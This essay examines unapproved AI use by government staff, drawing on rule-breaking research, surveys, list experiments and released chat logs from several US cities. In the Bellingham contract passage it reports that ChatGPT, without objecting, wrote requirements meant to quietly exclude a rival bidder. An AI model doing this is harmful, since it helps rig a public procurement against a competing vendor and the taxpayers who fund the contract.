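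Research on prosocial rule-breaking makes the idea easier to measure. The term means knowingly breaking a rule to help a client, a colleague or the organisation. Bernards and Schmidt (2025), in *Do You Dare to Break the Rules*, stress that it covers only breaches of an organisation's internal rules, not illegal acts. Their examples include giving someone longer to repay a debt and granting benefits to someone who would not normally qualify. Marta's use of an unapproved chatbot to get a letter out sooner would count under this definition, but pasting in medical details might not, because it could break data protection law.

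An official's motive also matters but is hard to observe. Wakeman, Yang and Moore distinguish people who break rules for selfish reasons, to fit in with colleagues or to help others. An official who saves an hour by using a chatbot may use it to help the next applicant or to go home early, and on many days she will do some of both.

Surveys have produced some evidence on what encourages well-meant breaches. *Prosocial rule breaking at the street level* (Fleming, 2020) found that formal rules and threats of punishment made child welfare social workers less willing to break rules to help others, while consistent rules and violations by co-workers made them more willing. But Bernards and Schmidt cite a 2022 study by Piatak and colleagues in which consistency reduced prosocial rule-breaking. A government therefore can't assume that more consistent AI rules will prevent well-meant breaches.

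Bernards and Schmidt surveyed 823 Dutch social welfare professionals and 63 of their supervisors. Professionals who felt uncertain about how to do their daily tasks reported less prosocial rule-breaking. The researchers propose that this is because people who lack other cues stick to the rules. Neither uncertainty about the team's goals nor the supervisor's leadership made a difference.

If that is right, officials may be cautious with an unfamiliar AI tool and become more willing to break the rules as they learn what it can do. Training that makes them more competent could then also make them more willing to use the tool where the policy forbids it. The finding is a correlation from a country that increasingly expects caseworkers to depart from rules when following them strictly would do harm, so it may not hold in stricter systems. It also depends on the rule being clear enough to follow.

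The climate in an office also seems to matter. *Rebel with a cause*, which surveyed more than 800 professionals in each of two waves, found more prosocial rule-breaking among those who felt psychologically safe, which roughly means that they could take a risk or admit a mistake without fear. Encouragement from supervisors was associated with more rule-breaking only where safety was high, and even that result was partial. Managers therefore face a trade-off, because staff who feel safe are probably also more likely to admit using a forbidden chatbot. Managers who frighten their staff may reduce breaches but hear about hardly any of those that remain.

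*Patients, Protocols, and Prosocial Behavior*, a study of emergency medical services, found that the tendency to break rules for others was related to the ethical climate at work but not to empathy. Officials' feelings about a particular client may still matter. In *Public service motivation and prosocial rule-breaking*, Weissmueller, De Waele and van Witteloostuijn theorised that people with a strong motivation to serve the public would be especially prone to break rules, and that this would lead to discrimination in favour of clients who arouse positive feelings. They presented invented cases to people in Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands. Bernards and Schmidt report that such rule-breaking was more likely when professionals saw the client positively. Breaking a rule on AI use to help one applicant can therefore be unfair to others.

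### Colleagues and early habits

Fleming's finding about co-workers suggests that officials learn what a rule means partly by watching one another. Brehm and Gates reached a similar view in *Working, Shirking, and Sabotage* (1997), which combined mathematical models and computer simulations with surveys, observational studies and administrative records. They concluded that how hard American bureaucrats work depends on the nature of the job, their fellow employees and their clients, and has little to do with supervisors' power to coerce them.

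We should expect chatbot use to cluster by team, even when every team is under the same policy. A new caseworker who sees three colleagues drafting letters in ChatGPT will conclude that a ban on chatbots is a formality. Colleagues can also reinforce a rule. If a team regularly swaps stories about chatbots inventing deadlines or producing embarrassing letters, its members may check their drafts carefully whether or not a form requires it.

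Officials also bring attitudes about rules to the job. Oberfield (2010), in *Rule Following and Discretion at Government's Frontlines*, studied how police officers and welfare caseworkers developed their usual approach to rules when dealing with citizens. Many shifted over their first two years, and some organisational influences were associated with where they ended up, but they stayed close to the expectations about rule-following they had arrived with.

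This suggests that AI training courses will do less than their designers hope, and that hiring matters more than most AI policymakers assume. Recruits who used chatbots at university may still follow the rules, because someone can be very used to a tool and still tend to ask for permission. Oberfield also studied how officials saw themselves as rule-followers, not whether they followed a given rule.

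Brehm and Gates's view of supervisors may be compatible with Fleming's finding that threats of punishment reduce rule-breaking, though the two seem to conflict, because Brehm and Gates studied effort and Fleming studied willingness to break a rule. A threat can stop an official from doing something forbidden without making her work more carefully. AI policies usually require both restraint and effort. Fear of punishment may help enforce a rule like "Do not use unapproved tools", which forbids an act, but colleagues' standards probably matter more for a rule like "Check the output", which requires care.

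### Deterrence and what it leaves out

Deterrence theory assumes that officials compare what they gain from breaking a rule with what they risk. They comply if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty is greater than the gain.

Suppose, for example, that an unapproved chatbot saves a caseworker 10 hours a week, and the penalty for using it would be as bad for her as losing 100 hours. Deterring her would then require a weekly chance of detection above 10 percent, because at 10 percent the expected penalty is 10 hours a week, the same as the time she saves.

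If the agency supplies an approved tool that saves 8 of those 10 hours, breaking the rule gains her only 2 extra hours a week, so a 2 percent chance of detection is enough to deter her. An agency that catches 5 percent of rule-breakers each week would therefore deter her only after it supplied the tool, even if supervision and penalties stayed the same.

| Tool the agency supplies | Weekly gain from breaking the rule | Weekly chance of detection needed |
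|---|---|---|
| None | 10 hours | 10 percent |
| One that saves 8 hours | 2 hours | 2 percent |

The example overstates the approved tool's usefulness by assuming that it covers the same work. Marta's county at first approved its assistant only for internal correspondence, so it would not help her with letters to applicants. Detection may also be far less likely than 2 percent a week if officials use their own phones. At half a percent, the expected penalty is half an hour a week, and the approved tool would have to save 9.5 of the 10 hours for her to gain nothing by breaking the rule. Officials don't know the true chance of detection, so they act on a guess, which may be much too high after a colleague's dismissal and much too low a year later.

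The calculation also leaves out conscience. The Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Rule Adherence* summarises a 2005 study in which Tyler and Blader contrasted a command-and-control approach, where employees follow rules because of outside forces such as surveillance, with a self-regulatory one, where they follow rules because they want to. Conscience can be included by subtracting it from the caseworker's gain. If breaking the rule bothers her as much as losing 4 hours a week, her gain from breaking it when she has no approved tool falls from 10 hours to 6, and a 6 percent chance of detection is enough to deter her.

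Colleagues can influence whether a caseworker follows a rule against using a chatbot. If everyone on her team uses it anyway, she may stop feeling bad about doing the same, and nobody is likely to report her. If her colleagues disapprove, she may comply even when there is almost no chance of formal detection.

The sum also doesn't distinguish between reasons for breaking the rule. *Rule Breaking in Organizations*, a review of the research, argues that how well responses ranging from punishment to compassion work probably depends on the type of rule-breaking. A warning may well stop an official who used a chatbot so she could leave work early, but one who used it because an applicant was about to lose his home may just hide it better next time, unless the agency gives her another way to help quickly.

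Requiring officials to check the output also increases the incentive to break the rules. Suppose careful checking takes 3 of the 8 hours that the approved tool saves. An official who follows all the rules then saves 5 hours, while a colleague who uses the forbidden chatbot and checks nothing still saves 10. This 5-hour difference raises the chance of detection needed to deter the colleague from 2 to 5 percent. The agency could lower it by making checks faster, for instance with a tool that shows the relevant regulation next to each sentence of the draft. It could also drop the checking requirement, which would make the approved tool more attractive but let more wrong deadlines reach applicants.

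## Surveys of unapproved AI use in government

Surveys suggest that about a quarter of professional and senior public employees use AI tools at work that their employer has not approved. The estimate is rough because surveys rarely include exactly this question and people tend not to admit conduct that could get them into trouble. There is also little evidence about caseworkers or police officers, who make up a small part of most samples.

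Five sets of figures are relevant here. The polling company Gallup regularly asks American employees about AI, and Semafor reported its results for the public sector. Thomson Reuters' *Future of Professionals Report 2026* (2026) covers professionals in law, tax and related fields, and Butler's *Shadow AI in government* (2026) gives the result for those in government. Public First's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026) is based on a survey of public servants in ten countries. The consultancy KPMG surveyed Canadian public servants, and Microsoft's *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools raising security concerns for UK organisations* covers British employees in all sectors.

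| Survey | When and where | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG | July–August 2025, Canada | 349 public servants | Using only publicly available AI tools | 50 percent of AI users |
| Microsoft | October 2025, UK | 2,003 employees | Having used unapproved consumer AI tools at work | 71 percent |
| Gallup | Late 2025, US | Public-sector employees | Using AI at work at least a few times a year | 43 percent |
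| Public First | November–December 2025, ten countries | 3,335 public servants | Using personal logins | 64 percent of enthusiastic AI users in poorly equipped workplaces |
| Thomson Reuters | March–April 2026, 62 countries | 1,816 professionals | Using AI tools their organisation had not sanctioned | 27 percent of those in government |

All the figures except Gallup's come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Thomson Reuters and Microsoft sell AI tools to employers, KPMG advises governments on technology, and Google sponsored the Public First survey. A high figure for unapproved use is a good argument for buying an approved tool. The figures may still be right, but this interest could influence which questions the companies ask and which answers they put in the headline.

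### How common unapproved use is

The Thomson Reuters survey came closest to measuring shadow AI. Across all employers, 34 percent of respondents said they used AI tools that their organisation "hasn't sanctioned, in ways it can't see". The share in government was about 27 percent, according to Butler. That figure may include people who broke no rule, because a tool is also unsanctioned if the employer has never mentioned it. It is also less precise than the full sample of 1,816 suggests, because only some of those respondents worked in government. If 200 did, for example, the margin of error would be about six percentage points in either direction.

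KPMG's figures suggest a similar range. Forty-eight percent of its respondents used AI tools for work. Half of these users relied on public tools alone, and another 17 percent combined them with tools from their employer, so about 32 percent of all respondents used a public tool. The share who did so without approval was probably lower, since some presumably had permission. An agency may, for example, allow a free chatbot for text without personal details.

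Gallup's 43 percent, up from 28 percent in the second quarter of 2024, counts any use of AI at work, approved or not. If people answered honestly, then at most 43 percent of American public employees were using shadow AI in late 2025. That upper limit has probably risen since. By the second quarter of 2026, 52 percent of all American workers told Gallup they used AI in their jobs, according to Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026).

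Even this simple measure depends heavily on who answers. Public First surveyed about 300 American public servants in the same quarter as Gallup. It found that 76 percent used AI in their private lives and that 72 percent of this group also used it at work. At least 55 percent of the sample therefore used AI at work, 12 points more than in Gallup's poll. With a sample this small, chance might explain half of that gap. Recruitment may explain some of the rest. According to its *Methodology*, Public First drew respondents from panels of people who opt in to online surveys for a small payment. Such people probably use AI more than public employees who rarely sit at a computer.

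Microsoft's 71 percent, the highest figure in the table, is not specific to government. At least 500 of the respondents worked in public sector organisations, but Microsoft's account gives no separate result for them. SC Media UK's *UK's NCSC warns of security risks from unapproved AI tools* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, cited a figure of 71 percent of UK employees in a warning about shadow AI, apparently from Microsoft's research. The head of a benefits office who reads the warning could easily conclude that seven in ten of her caseworkers use unapproved AI tools, which the survey does not show.

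There is less evidence from Europe. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre surveyed public managers in seven EU countries. *GenAI in the shadows*, by Boucher, Tangi and colleagues, reports that a "substantial minority" of them used generative AI tools for their own work or planned to, and that much of this happened on their own initiative without any formal policy. The conference abstract gives no percentages. The data probably come from the March 2024 survey of 576 managers described in *What factors influence perceived artificial intelligence adoption by public managers?* (Grimmelikhuijsen and Tangi, 2024). But the published questionnaire for that survey covers what the managers' organisations had adopted and has no question about the managers' own use of chatbots, so it is unclear what question they were answering. If the data do date from early 2024, they are also old, as Gallup's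 public-sector figure rose by half in the following year and a half. The centre has since published *GenAI in EU public administrations* (2026), but that study is based on 31 interviews, so it cannot measure how common a practice is.

### One office, several percentages

Even if everyone answers honestly, surveys of the same workplace can produce very different percentages, depending on what they count as unapproved use and whether they include all staff or only AI users. In a hypothetical county agency with 200 employees, 100 use AI at work, and 60 of them log in with a personal account. Of those 60, 20 use a chatbot that the county allows for text without client details, and 40 use tools it has never approved. Only 10 of the 40 work in a department that has banned such tools. A surveyor could truthfully report that 60 percent of AI users rely on personal logins, that 20 percent of staff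 use unapproved tools ("shadow AI"), or that 5 percent of staff break a ban.

Public First's 64 percent is a number of the first kind, but it covers only enthusiastic users in "low-enablement" environments, where approved tools and technical support are scarce. In the same group, 70 percent had used AI for work without their manager knowing. They had not necessarily used a forbidden tool, because managers don't hear about every permitted use.

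*Shadow AI Crisis*, an article by Kiteworks, a company that sells data security software, lists among its key points that 64 percent of public servants in agencies without approved AI tools use personal logins. The figure covers only "enthusiastic" public servants, a qualification that the article leaves out of the key points but includes further down the page. Employees who dislike AI presumably use personal accounts much less, so the share among all staff in these agencies should be well below 64 percent.

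Secret use of AI differs from unapproved use. Axios' *Secret chatbot use causes workplace rifts* (2025) reports that 42 percent of office workers used generative AI at work and that one in three of these kept it secret, or about 14 percent of all office workers. Some of them may be hiding an approved tool from colleagues who would think less of them for using it. Other workers, outside the 14 percent, may openly use an unapproved tool because their supervisor does the same.

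Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *Are your employees lying to you?* describes research in which nearly half of employees admitted to using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies, including uploading customer records to public AI platforms. This category is broader than the use of unapproved tools, since an employee can also break policy by giving an approved assistant prohibited data. The research covers employees in general, and government staff may face stricter rules, heavier penalties or both.

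### Frontline staff and office staff

Only 13 percent of Public First's respondents were frontline or service delivery workers, while 40 percent were managers, supervisors or senior leaders. The frontline group had about 430 people, or 43 per country if they were spread evenly. In a group of 43, a result of 50 percent has a margin of error of about 15 points in either direction. The category is also broad, since it could include receptionists, who deliver a service but don't decide anyone's case.

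Other surveys are weighted even more towards office staff. KPMG targeted leaders and senior professionals and included some of its own clients. Global Government Forum's *GenAI on the rise* draws on a summer 2025 survey of 287 British public servants in finance, transformation and digital roles. Grimmelikhuijsen and Tangi surveyed only managers and excluded everyone who gave health care or education as their sector, which leaves out most hospitals and schools. Thomson Reuters may have reached some frontline officials, such as tax auditors who decide individual cases, but its published results do not separate them from government lawyers who never meet the public.

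Survey results for managers are a poor guide to AI use among the people they manage. Makridis (2026), in *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, used Gallup data on more than 30,000 American employees across the economy. By early 2026, a little over 40 percent of senior leaders used AI frequently, compared with a little over 20 percent of employees who managed nobody.

In the four-region survey *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*, frontline workers used generative AI slightly more than their colleagues but knew less about the guidelines. The higher use does not contradict Makridis, who compared ranks, because individual contributors also include many office workers without management duties. If caseworkers use chatbots as often as policy staff do but know the rules less well, a larger share of their use is probably unapproved. This is inferred from two separate results,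 and a survey that asked caseworkers directly about approval could easily overturn it.

### The reasons people give

Microsoft asked British employees why they used unapproved AI tools. The most common reason it reports, given by 41 percent, was that they were used to these tools in their private lives. Another reason, given by 28 percent, was that their employer did not provide an approved option. If an agency buys an assistant, many of its staff may therefore keep using the chatbot they already know, at least until the new one works as well. Public employees may answer differently from the rest of the workforce, particularly in agencies that have not bought an assistant.

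Axios mentions other reasons among office workers, including unclear guidelines, bans on favourite tools, the wish for an advantage over colleagues and the fear of looking replaceable. This fear explains why someone would hide AI use, but not why they would prefer an unapproved tool to an approved one.

Butler blames unapproved AI use in government on slow procurement and heavy workloads. She says that agencies take a long time to approve software while free tools are available immediately, and that most employees who use them are trying to keep up with their work. *Generative AI is already widespread in the Public Sector* (January 2024) similarly noted that free chatbots had made AI available to operational staff who were increasingly short of time. Butler's explanation fits Lipsky's account of frontline work well, but it is her own, and she does not cite answers from the government professionals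 in the Thomson Reuters survey.

KPMG also asked people who did not use AI for work why they didn't. Thirty percent saw no benefit in it, another 30 percent lacked training or did not know how to use it, and 12 percent said that their employer prohibited it. Non-users made up 52 percent of the sample, so those who cited a prohibition were about 6 percent of all respondents. This share may be small because few Canadian agencies have banned AI, or because many have banned it but their staff use it anyway. KPMG would have to ask users about bans as well to determine which is true.

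### Where the employer supplies an approved tool

Public First calls the 64 and 70 percent figures "clear signs" that gaps in access drive shadow AI. If they do, unapproved use should be lower where the employer supplies an approved tool, but the index gives no matching figures for enthusiastic users in well-equipped workplaces. If 60 percent of those users also used personal logins, better access would have made hardly any difference.

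Public First sorted workplaces by an enablement score that partly reflects whether people use workplace tools "rather than personal or shadow systems". Someone who relies on a personal login therefore tends to lower her own workplace's score, so a low score is not independent evidence of why she relies on it.

A survey could avoid both faults and still not show whether buying an assistant reduces unapproved use. Agencies that buy one probably also have more money, clearer policies and technical staff who block other chatbots, any of which could reduce unapproved use. Causation can also run the other way, since some agencies will buy an assistant because they have discovered that their staff use free ones. A survey soon after the purchase might then find more shadow AI where an approved tool exists. Supplying a tool also changes what counts as approved. If Marta's county licenses the chatbot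 she already has on her phone and lets her use her existing account, shadow AI falls even though she works exactly as before.

A lack of tools also keeps some public servants from using AI at work. In low-enablement organisations, 33 percent of those who used AI in their private lives never used it at work. If their agencies supplied an assistant, some of them would start, and the agencies would have more AI drafts to check even if every draft came from an approved tool. A trial that gave some teams the tool months before others and counted unapproved use in both groups would provide better evidence.

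### What people do not admit

Even a well-designed question about shadow AI requires people to admit to using AI without approval. One way around this is to ask them about others. In *Underreporting of AI Use*, Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) surveyed 338 university students. About 60 percent said they used AI themselves, but the students estimated that about 90 percent of their peers did. The paper attributes the gap to social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. Some of the gap could also come from students overestimating their peers' AI use, as people may do with any widely discussed behaviour.

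Officials who admit to using unapproved AI could lose their jobs as well as make a bad impression, so their honesty depends heavily on who is asking. *Understanding Labor Market Discrimination Against Transgender People* (2022), a study of attitudes that people may hesitate to express, notes that anonymous online surveys can draw fairly truthful answers. Surveys with less privacy may therefore draw less truthful ones. A questionnaire sent by the agency's own IT department to officials' work email addresses would be a particularly bad way to measure unapproved use.

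A list experiment gives respondents more protection. The researcher randomly divides them into two groups. The first group sees three harmless statements, such as "I worked from home last week", and each person reports only how many are true. The second group sees the same three statements and a fourth: "Last month I used an AI tool for work that my employer has not approved." They also give only a number, so a caseworker who answers "two" does not reveal which two are true. If the average is 1.5 in the first group and 1.8 in the second, the difference of 0.3 means about 30 percent of staff used an unapproved tool last month.

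*Hidden Topics* (2026), which applies the technique to language models, sets out the two assumptions behind it: the extra statement must not change how people respond to the others, and people must report the total truthfully. The second assumption fails if all four statements are true for someone, because answering "four" reveals that the extra statement is true for them. Researchers therefore include at least one harmless statement that few people can agree with.

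This protection makes the estimate much less precise. Suppose an agency has 300 respondents, each harmless statement is true for half of them, and the statements are unrelated. If a direct question found 30 percent, the margin of error would be about 5 points. For the list experiment it would be about 21 points, because the harmless statements add random variation and each group contains only half of the respondents. A result of 30 percent would then be compatible with a true figure anywhere from 9 to 51 percent. A single benefits office could learn almost nothing this way, but a national government could get a useful estimate by pooling thousands of caseworkers from many agencies.

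Researchers have used list experiments to study forbidden AI use. Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, applied the method to Vietnamese students who cheat with chatbots. In July 2026, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, tried it on 2,500 paid participants in online studies. They asked 504 of them directly whether they had ever used an AI tool to help complete a study, and 11.3 percent said yes. The other 1,996 received a more efficient version of the list experiment, in which everyone answers two lists and the sensitive statement appears in only one of them. The resulting estimate was 14.2 percent. The difference was not statistically significant, and the list experiment had a wider margin of error than the direct question despite having four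 times as many respondents.

People may hide more AI use than that result suggests. Sehgal and colleagues also had the ChatGPT histories of 408 other participants who used it at least weekly, and 68 percent of them had used it on a study at least once. About 63 percent of the 2,500 survey respondents were also weekly users. If they behaved like the 408, at least 43 percent of the whole sample had used AI on a study, three times the list estimate. The comparison is loose, because people who donate their histories may be unusual. The 408 had also completed about 1,750 studies each on average, and the researchers' software had to misclassify only one of these to count somebody as a user. Survey respondents may also have forgotten one occasion among hundreds, which a list experiment cannot correct for. None of these people were surveyed as officials, and the statement respondents saw did not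 mention whether the use was allowed, so they had less reason to lie than a caseworker under a ban.

A list experiment also can't help when people don't know they are breaking a rule. Public First's factsheet *Public Sector AI Adoption* reports that about two in five of its 345 British respondents were unsure what they were permitted to use AI for at work. Marta, who considers a refusal letter internal until she signs it, would truthfully answer that she uses only approved tools for approved purposes. A surveyor would learn more by asking her which tool she opened last week, with whose account and for which document, and comparing her answers with the county's list of approved uses.

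## Chat logs and documents that show what officials did

A chatbot account usually keeps a history of what its user typed and what the chatbot answered. It is better evidence of how an official uses AI than a survey answer, because she produced it before anyone asked her about it. A reader who also has the resulting letter or report can see which of the chatbot's sentences she kept and which she changed.

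The chat history doesn't show what Marta read, already knew or discussed with a colleague. Journalists and researchers also have to obtain it. In the United States, they use public records requests, which oblige a government body to hand over documents unless the law exempts them. The examples that reporters have published come mostly from office staff, such as planners, communications officers and mayors' assistants. A few come from police officers, and hardly any come from caseworkers like Marta.

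### What officials ask chatbots to do

*GovChat* (2026) presents the first research collection of government chatbot logs. It contains 3,216 chat threads from 2023 to 2026, which 15 state and local jurisdictions in Texas, California, Washington, Georgia and Minnesota released in response to records requests. Officials used 651 of the threads (20.2 percent) for policy analysis, 508 (15.8 percent) for contracting and 319 (about 10 percent) for public outreach. They also used chatbots for ordinary office work like drafting emails.

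These shares differ from those in the public chat collections that researchers usually study. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that WildChat contains chats from people who found a free public chatbot service and agreed to release their conversations, while ShareChat contains conversations that users had shared through public links. Officials do not choose to publish the logs that their employers release in response to records requests, so those logs should contain more of the work officials would rather keep private.

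Policy analysis and contracting involve more discretion than correcting grammar. An official who asks a chatbot what a city should demand of a supplier may be letting it make part of the decision. *GovChat* lists the delegation of value-laden judgements among the risks in the logs.

Another risk is false information about the law. Of the legal citations that the chatbots generated, 19 percent were wrong. The logs mix early chatbots with much better recent ones, so this is not the error rate of current models. Officials may also have removed many of the errors before anyone else saw them. Still, even a low error rate matters when a document contains several citations. If errors are independent, a memo with five citations has a 65 percent chance of containing at least one wrong citation at an error rate of 19 percent, and an almost 10 percent chance at a hypothetical rate of 2 percent.

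### Tools and confidential data in two Washington cities

The fullest account of how staff treated actual AI rules covers Everett and Bellingham, two cities in Washington State. Two public broadcasters, KNKX and Cascade PBS, asked nearly a dozen cities for two years of ChatGPT logs and received thousands of pages (Sanford, 2025, *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work*). Most of the chats were for mundane tasks such as debugging code, summarising meeting notes and softening the tone of emails.

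The logs are little help in judging whether staff followed the duty to use approved tools, because neither city had limited its staff to a single tool. Everett paid for ChatGPT subscriptions for four employees who asked for them, and others used the free version. Some chat histories go back to 2023, when "early adopters" began to experiment on their own, according to Everett's mayor, Cassie Franklin. By August 2025 both mayors were encouraging staff to use AI, although Everett had started to move everyone to a single approved product.

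Staff broke the rule on protected data. Sanford (2025), in *As Washington state government officials embrace AI, policies are still catching up*, reports that Washington's guidelines for state employees advised against putting confidential data into chatbots, and that Bellingham city staff received the same advice in training. Yet a Bellingham IT employee gave ChatGPT the city's code for tracking homeless encampments and asked for help debugging it. A police detective's chats contained information about an open case. Reporters learned of these entries because records officers had blacked out the confidential parts before releasing the logs.

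Counting redactions would understate how much sensitive personal information officials shared with chatbots, because many other logs contained such information that did not meet the legal threshold for redaction. For example, when an elderly man wrote to the city of Bellingham that he couldn't afford his utility bills, an official pasted his email into ChatGPT and asked for "a sympathetic response". State law may well let the public read that email, but the man probably did not expect the city to share details of his finances with a technology company.

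### Why nobody labelled the text

In its 2023 guidelines, Washington asked state employees to label all AI-generated content with the model, the exact prompt and the name of the person who reviewed it. In the summer of 2024, Everett's IT department advised city staff to clearly label anything AI had wholly or partly written if it went to people outside the city to inform public policy decisions. None of the records Sanford reviewed had a label.

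Staff did not necessarily break a rule every time. The state guidelines were written for state employees, and Bellingham had no formal AI policy of its own. Everett's guidance covered only external material on policy, so an Instagram post about the first day of spring probably needed no label. Nobody has counted the documents that the guidance covered, which is necessary to calculate a compliance rate.

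But some cases are fairly clear. In spring 2025, Franklin sent a letter urging a member of Congress to co-sponsor a bill that would make it easier for cities to buy police drones. ChatGPT had written the whole letter from a three-sentence prompt. The letter concerned public policy and went to someone outside the city, and the guidance had been in force for months.

City leaders gave several reasons for leaving labels off. Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, thought labels would become unnecessary because AI was "becoming everywhere all the time". Melissa Morin, the city's communications director, saw no need for them when staff only used AI to make technical language more readable. Everett's communications manager, Simone Tarver, was unsure where AI-assisted writing ends and AI-generated writing begins. Franklin believed people would want to know about AI use, but she was "quite comfortable" with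 her staff's use of it. She couldn't remember whether they had told her about the drone letter.

All these people are mayors or managers. Their reasons help explain why nobody enforced the guidance, but they may not explain why employees left off labels. An employee may have forgotten the rule or never read it. Theories of frontline work suggest that staff learn what a rule means by watching others. If so, a mayor who signs unlabelled letters teaches staff that the rule is optional.

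Don Burdick, Bellingham's IT director, gave the most developed argument against disclosure. He argued that employees who evaluate a chatbot's text before sending it take responsibility for the content, so they have nothing to disclose. On this view, a label warns readers that the text is unchecked. That fits Morin's greater unease about unlabelled AI images, which staff don't check or alter as they do text. But a label also records that AI was used, and some recipients care who wrote to them even if every word is correct.

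In February 2025, Bre Garcia complained to the city of Bellingham that it had not cleared snow from her street. A staff member pasted her complaint into ChatGPT and asked for a reply "acknowledging the concerns but letting them know we did have crews out plowing". The staff member added four words to the result and sent it. Garcia found the reply a little dismissive even before reporters told her where it came from. A label in the state's format would also have shown her the prompt, which gives staff a reason to leave such labels off.

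### Which errors staff caught

Staff did better at checking. Sanford found that they had corrected most of the numerous errors in ChatGPT's drafts of official documents. The errors included invented passenger figures for Bellingham's airport and, in a social media policy that an Everett police officer requested for a crime analyst, a citation to a state law that does not exist. In another chat, ChatGPT produced a summary for an Everett employee in which 29 public comments on the city's development plan showed "significant concerns" about rapid growth. The employee, who had looked at the comments, replied that their overall tone was supportive of more housing. The summary was plausible, and nobody could have caught the mistake from it alone.

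Staff probably caught a smaller share of errors than it appears from the logs. A reporter can easily spot an error if the user complained about it in the chat or removed it from the final document. To find an error that nobody noticed, the reporter has to check every claim against its source.

How many people read a document before it goes out also matters. Everett's city council approved a development plan that included large paragraphs of ChatGPT's text, and the published version doesn't appear to contain factual errors. Franklin wasn't worried about the plan because so many people had overseen it. The reply to Garcia went out the same evening, apparently after one person had edited it. It told her that crews had made multiple trips to her street, but the quoted part of the prompt mentions only that crews were out. The staff member may have known about the trips from another source, but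 the log doesn't show whether they did. Most letters from caseworkers are read by as few people as this reply was before they are sent.

Logs can also make a chatbot's contribution look larger than it was. An Everett employee had ChatGPT write a speech for Mayor Franklin, but a video shows that the speech Franklin gave was only vaguely similar. Another employee used ChatGPT to generate letters of support for a $7 million housing grant, and almost all of the 23 letters in the final application were identical to ChatGPT's versions. Researchers with only the chats could not tell these two cases apart.

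### A copied policy and a disputed contract

Bellingham also used ChatGPT to write its rules on AI. Over more than a year, an IT department employee asked it many questions about AI policy and once told it to create an example policy for a city government. Seven of the ten guiding principles in the city's draft appear partly copied from ChatGPT's answers. Sanford reports that the main change was replacing "AI system" with "solution". Burdick replied that staff had vetted the text, with "a lot of back-and-forth".

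Starting from a generic text is acceptable, and cities often copy one another's policies. Everett based its policy on a template from a coalition of cities. But a chatbot with no information about an office will tend to write principles vague enough to suit any office.

A more serious case concerns a contract for utility billing software. According to KNKX's *Bellingham staffer asked ChatGPT to 'exclude' vendor from city contract* (2026), a city employee was put in charge of replacing the old system in January 2025. After several companies gave demonstrations, the employee wrote that VertexOne was "by far everyone's strong preference" on technology. The purchasing manager said the city would still have to hold a competition. In a draft email, the employee described this as "jumping through hoops" to buy a product they had already explored.

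The employee then asked ChatGPT for requirements that would "favor VertexOne over Origin Smart City", its closest rival, and later asked it to tailor one requirement to exclude Origin "without explicitly saying so". ChatGPT complied without objecting. At least 16 of the 350 requirements in the final document match ChatGPT's text word for word, including the one meant to exclude Origin. The employee also sat on the committee that scored the bids. VertexOne won with 275 points to Origin's 190, although its bid was about $1 million higher.

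Lund called the allegations "very serious" and said that using AI to get around purchasing policies was unacceptable, but also said there was "more context than what's available at face value". The city hired an independent investigator and expected a result in early 2026, but it does not appear to have published one. KNKX found no sign that the employee had a financial interest in VertexOne. It is unclear how much the 16 requirements affected the scores, and the committee might have chosen VertexOne without them.

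If the allegations are true, the employee could have followed all four of the usual duties in AI use rules, by using an approved chatbot, keeping confidential data out of it, labelling the text and checking every line, and the requirements would still have favoured one company. Purchasing law forbids such favouritism whether or not the official uses AI. The chatbot's main effect may have been to leave evidence. Andrew Hamilton, a lawyer who specialises in procurement fraud, told KNKX that such cases usually come to light through a whistleblower.

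### A city manager's complete history

Cascade PBS's *The Newsfeed* reports that the Washington stories led to similar investigations elsewhere. The most detailed log to emerge since then belongs to Lee Spell, the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, which has about 20,000 people. Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026) is based on an export of Spell's entire ChatGPT history, with 1,974 sessions from November 2023 to September 2026. Spell is not a frontline official, but his history shows what a promise of human review can mean in practice.

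Kingsland had no AI policy, so Spell broke no AI rule. Spell told the reporter that a person reviews every ordinance, and that the city uses ChatGPT's text as written if it needs no editing. AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026), a summary of the investigation, notes that some sessions lasted as little as three minutes before the text went on the council's agenda. The council passed an anti-discrimination policy with only the contact details changed, four days after ChatGPT produced it from a single prompt.

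The errors that survived are stronger evidence of careless review than the short sessions, since Spell could have printed a draft and read it for an hour. In December 2025 Spell pasted another county's proposed rules for data centres into ChatGPT and asked it to rewrite them for Kingsland. The ordinance limited large data centres to light and "heavy industrial" zones, but according to Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026), Kingsland's code has no heavy industrial district. The council approved the ordinance in March. *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* (Downing, 2026) reports that the council later rescinded it. A separate package of water rules included a yearly $25 fee that, according to the city's water superintendent, should have been a one-time charge. The superintendent could spot the mistake because they knew how the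 fee was supposed to work.

People also make mistakes when they draft ordinances by hand, and nobody has compared Spell's earlier work with these texts. Review failed at least twice in Kingsland, but we can't tell from this case whether ChatGPT made the city's laws worse.

The history also contains remarks that no survey would capture. The council had passed the data centre rules without a public hearing, which state law requires before zoning decisions. After someone raised this at a meeting, Spell asked ChatGPT to reword an email so it would not sound "like we broke the law". Spell says a hearing may not have been necessary.

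### Which chats never become public

Spell's export was unusual. The reporter had sent more than 150 requests to over 120 local governments. Some refused, citing legal privilege, many were still searching when Transformer published the story, and a handful sent screenshots of a few chats. In Washington, reporters focused on Everett and Bellingham because these cities had responded fastest and most fully, while Seattle was releasing its records in instalments. Cities that respond quickly may be a poor guide to the rest, because they could have better record-keeping or be more relaxed about AI and have less to hide.

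Even a cooperative city can release only the chats its staff have kept. Bellingham's release contained none from Lund, who had used both ChatGPT and Claude for work. Lund told Sanford that her chats weren't saved because she hadn't been logged in. She considered them "transitory" records, which officials need not keep for long, and said she now makes sure to log in. Several employees' logs end with a question to ChatGPT about how to export their history. Employees who export their own chats can delete some first, and someone who used a forbidden chatbot on a personal account may not mention the account.

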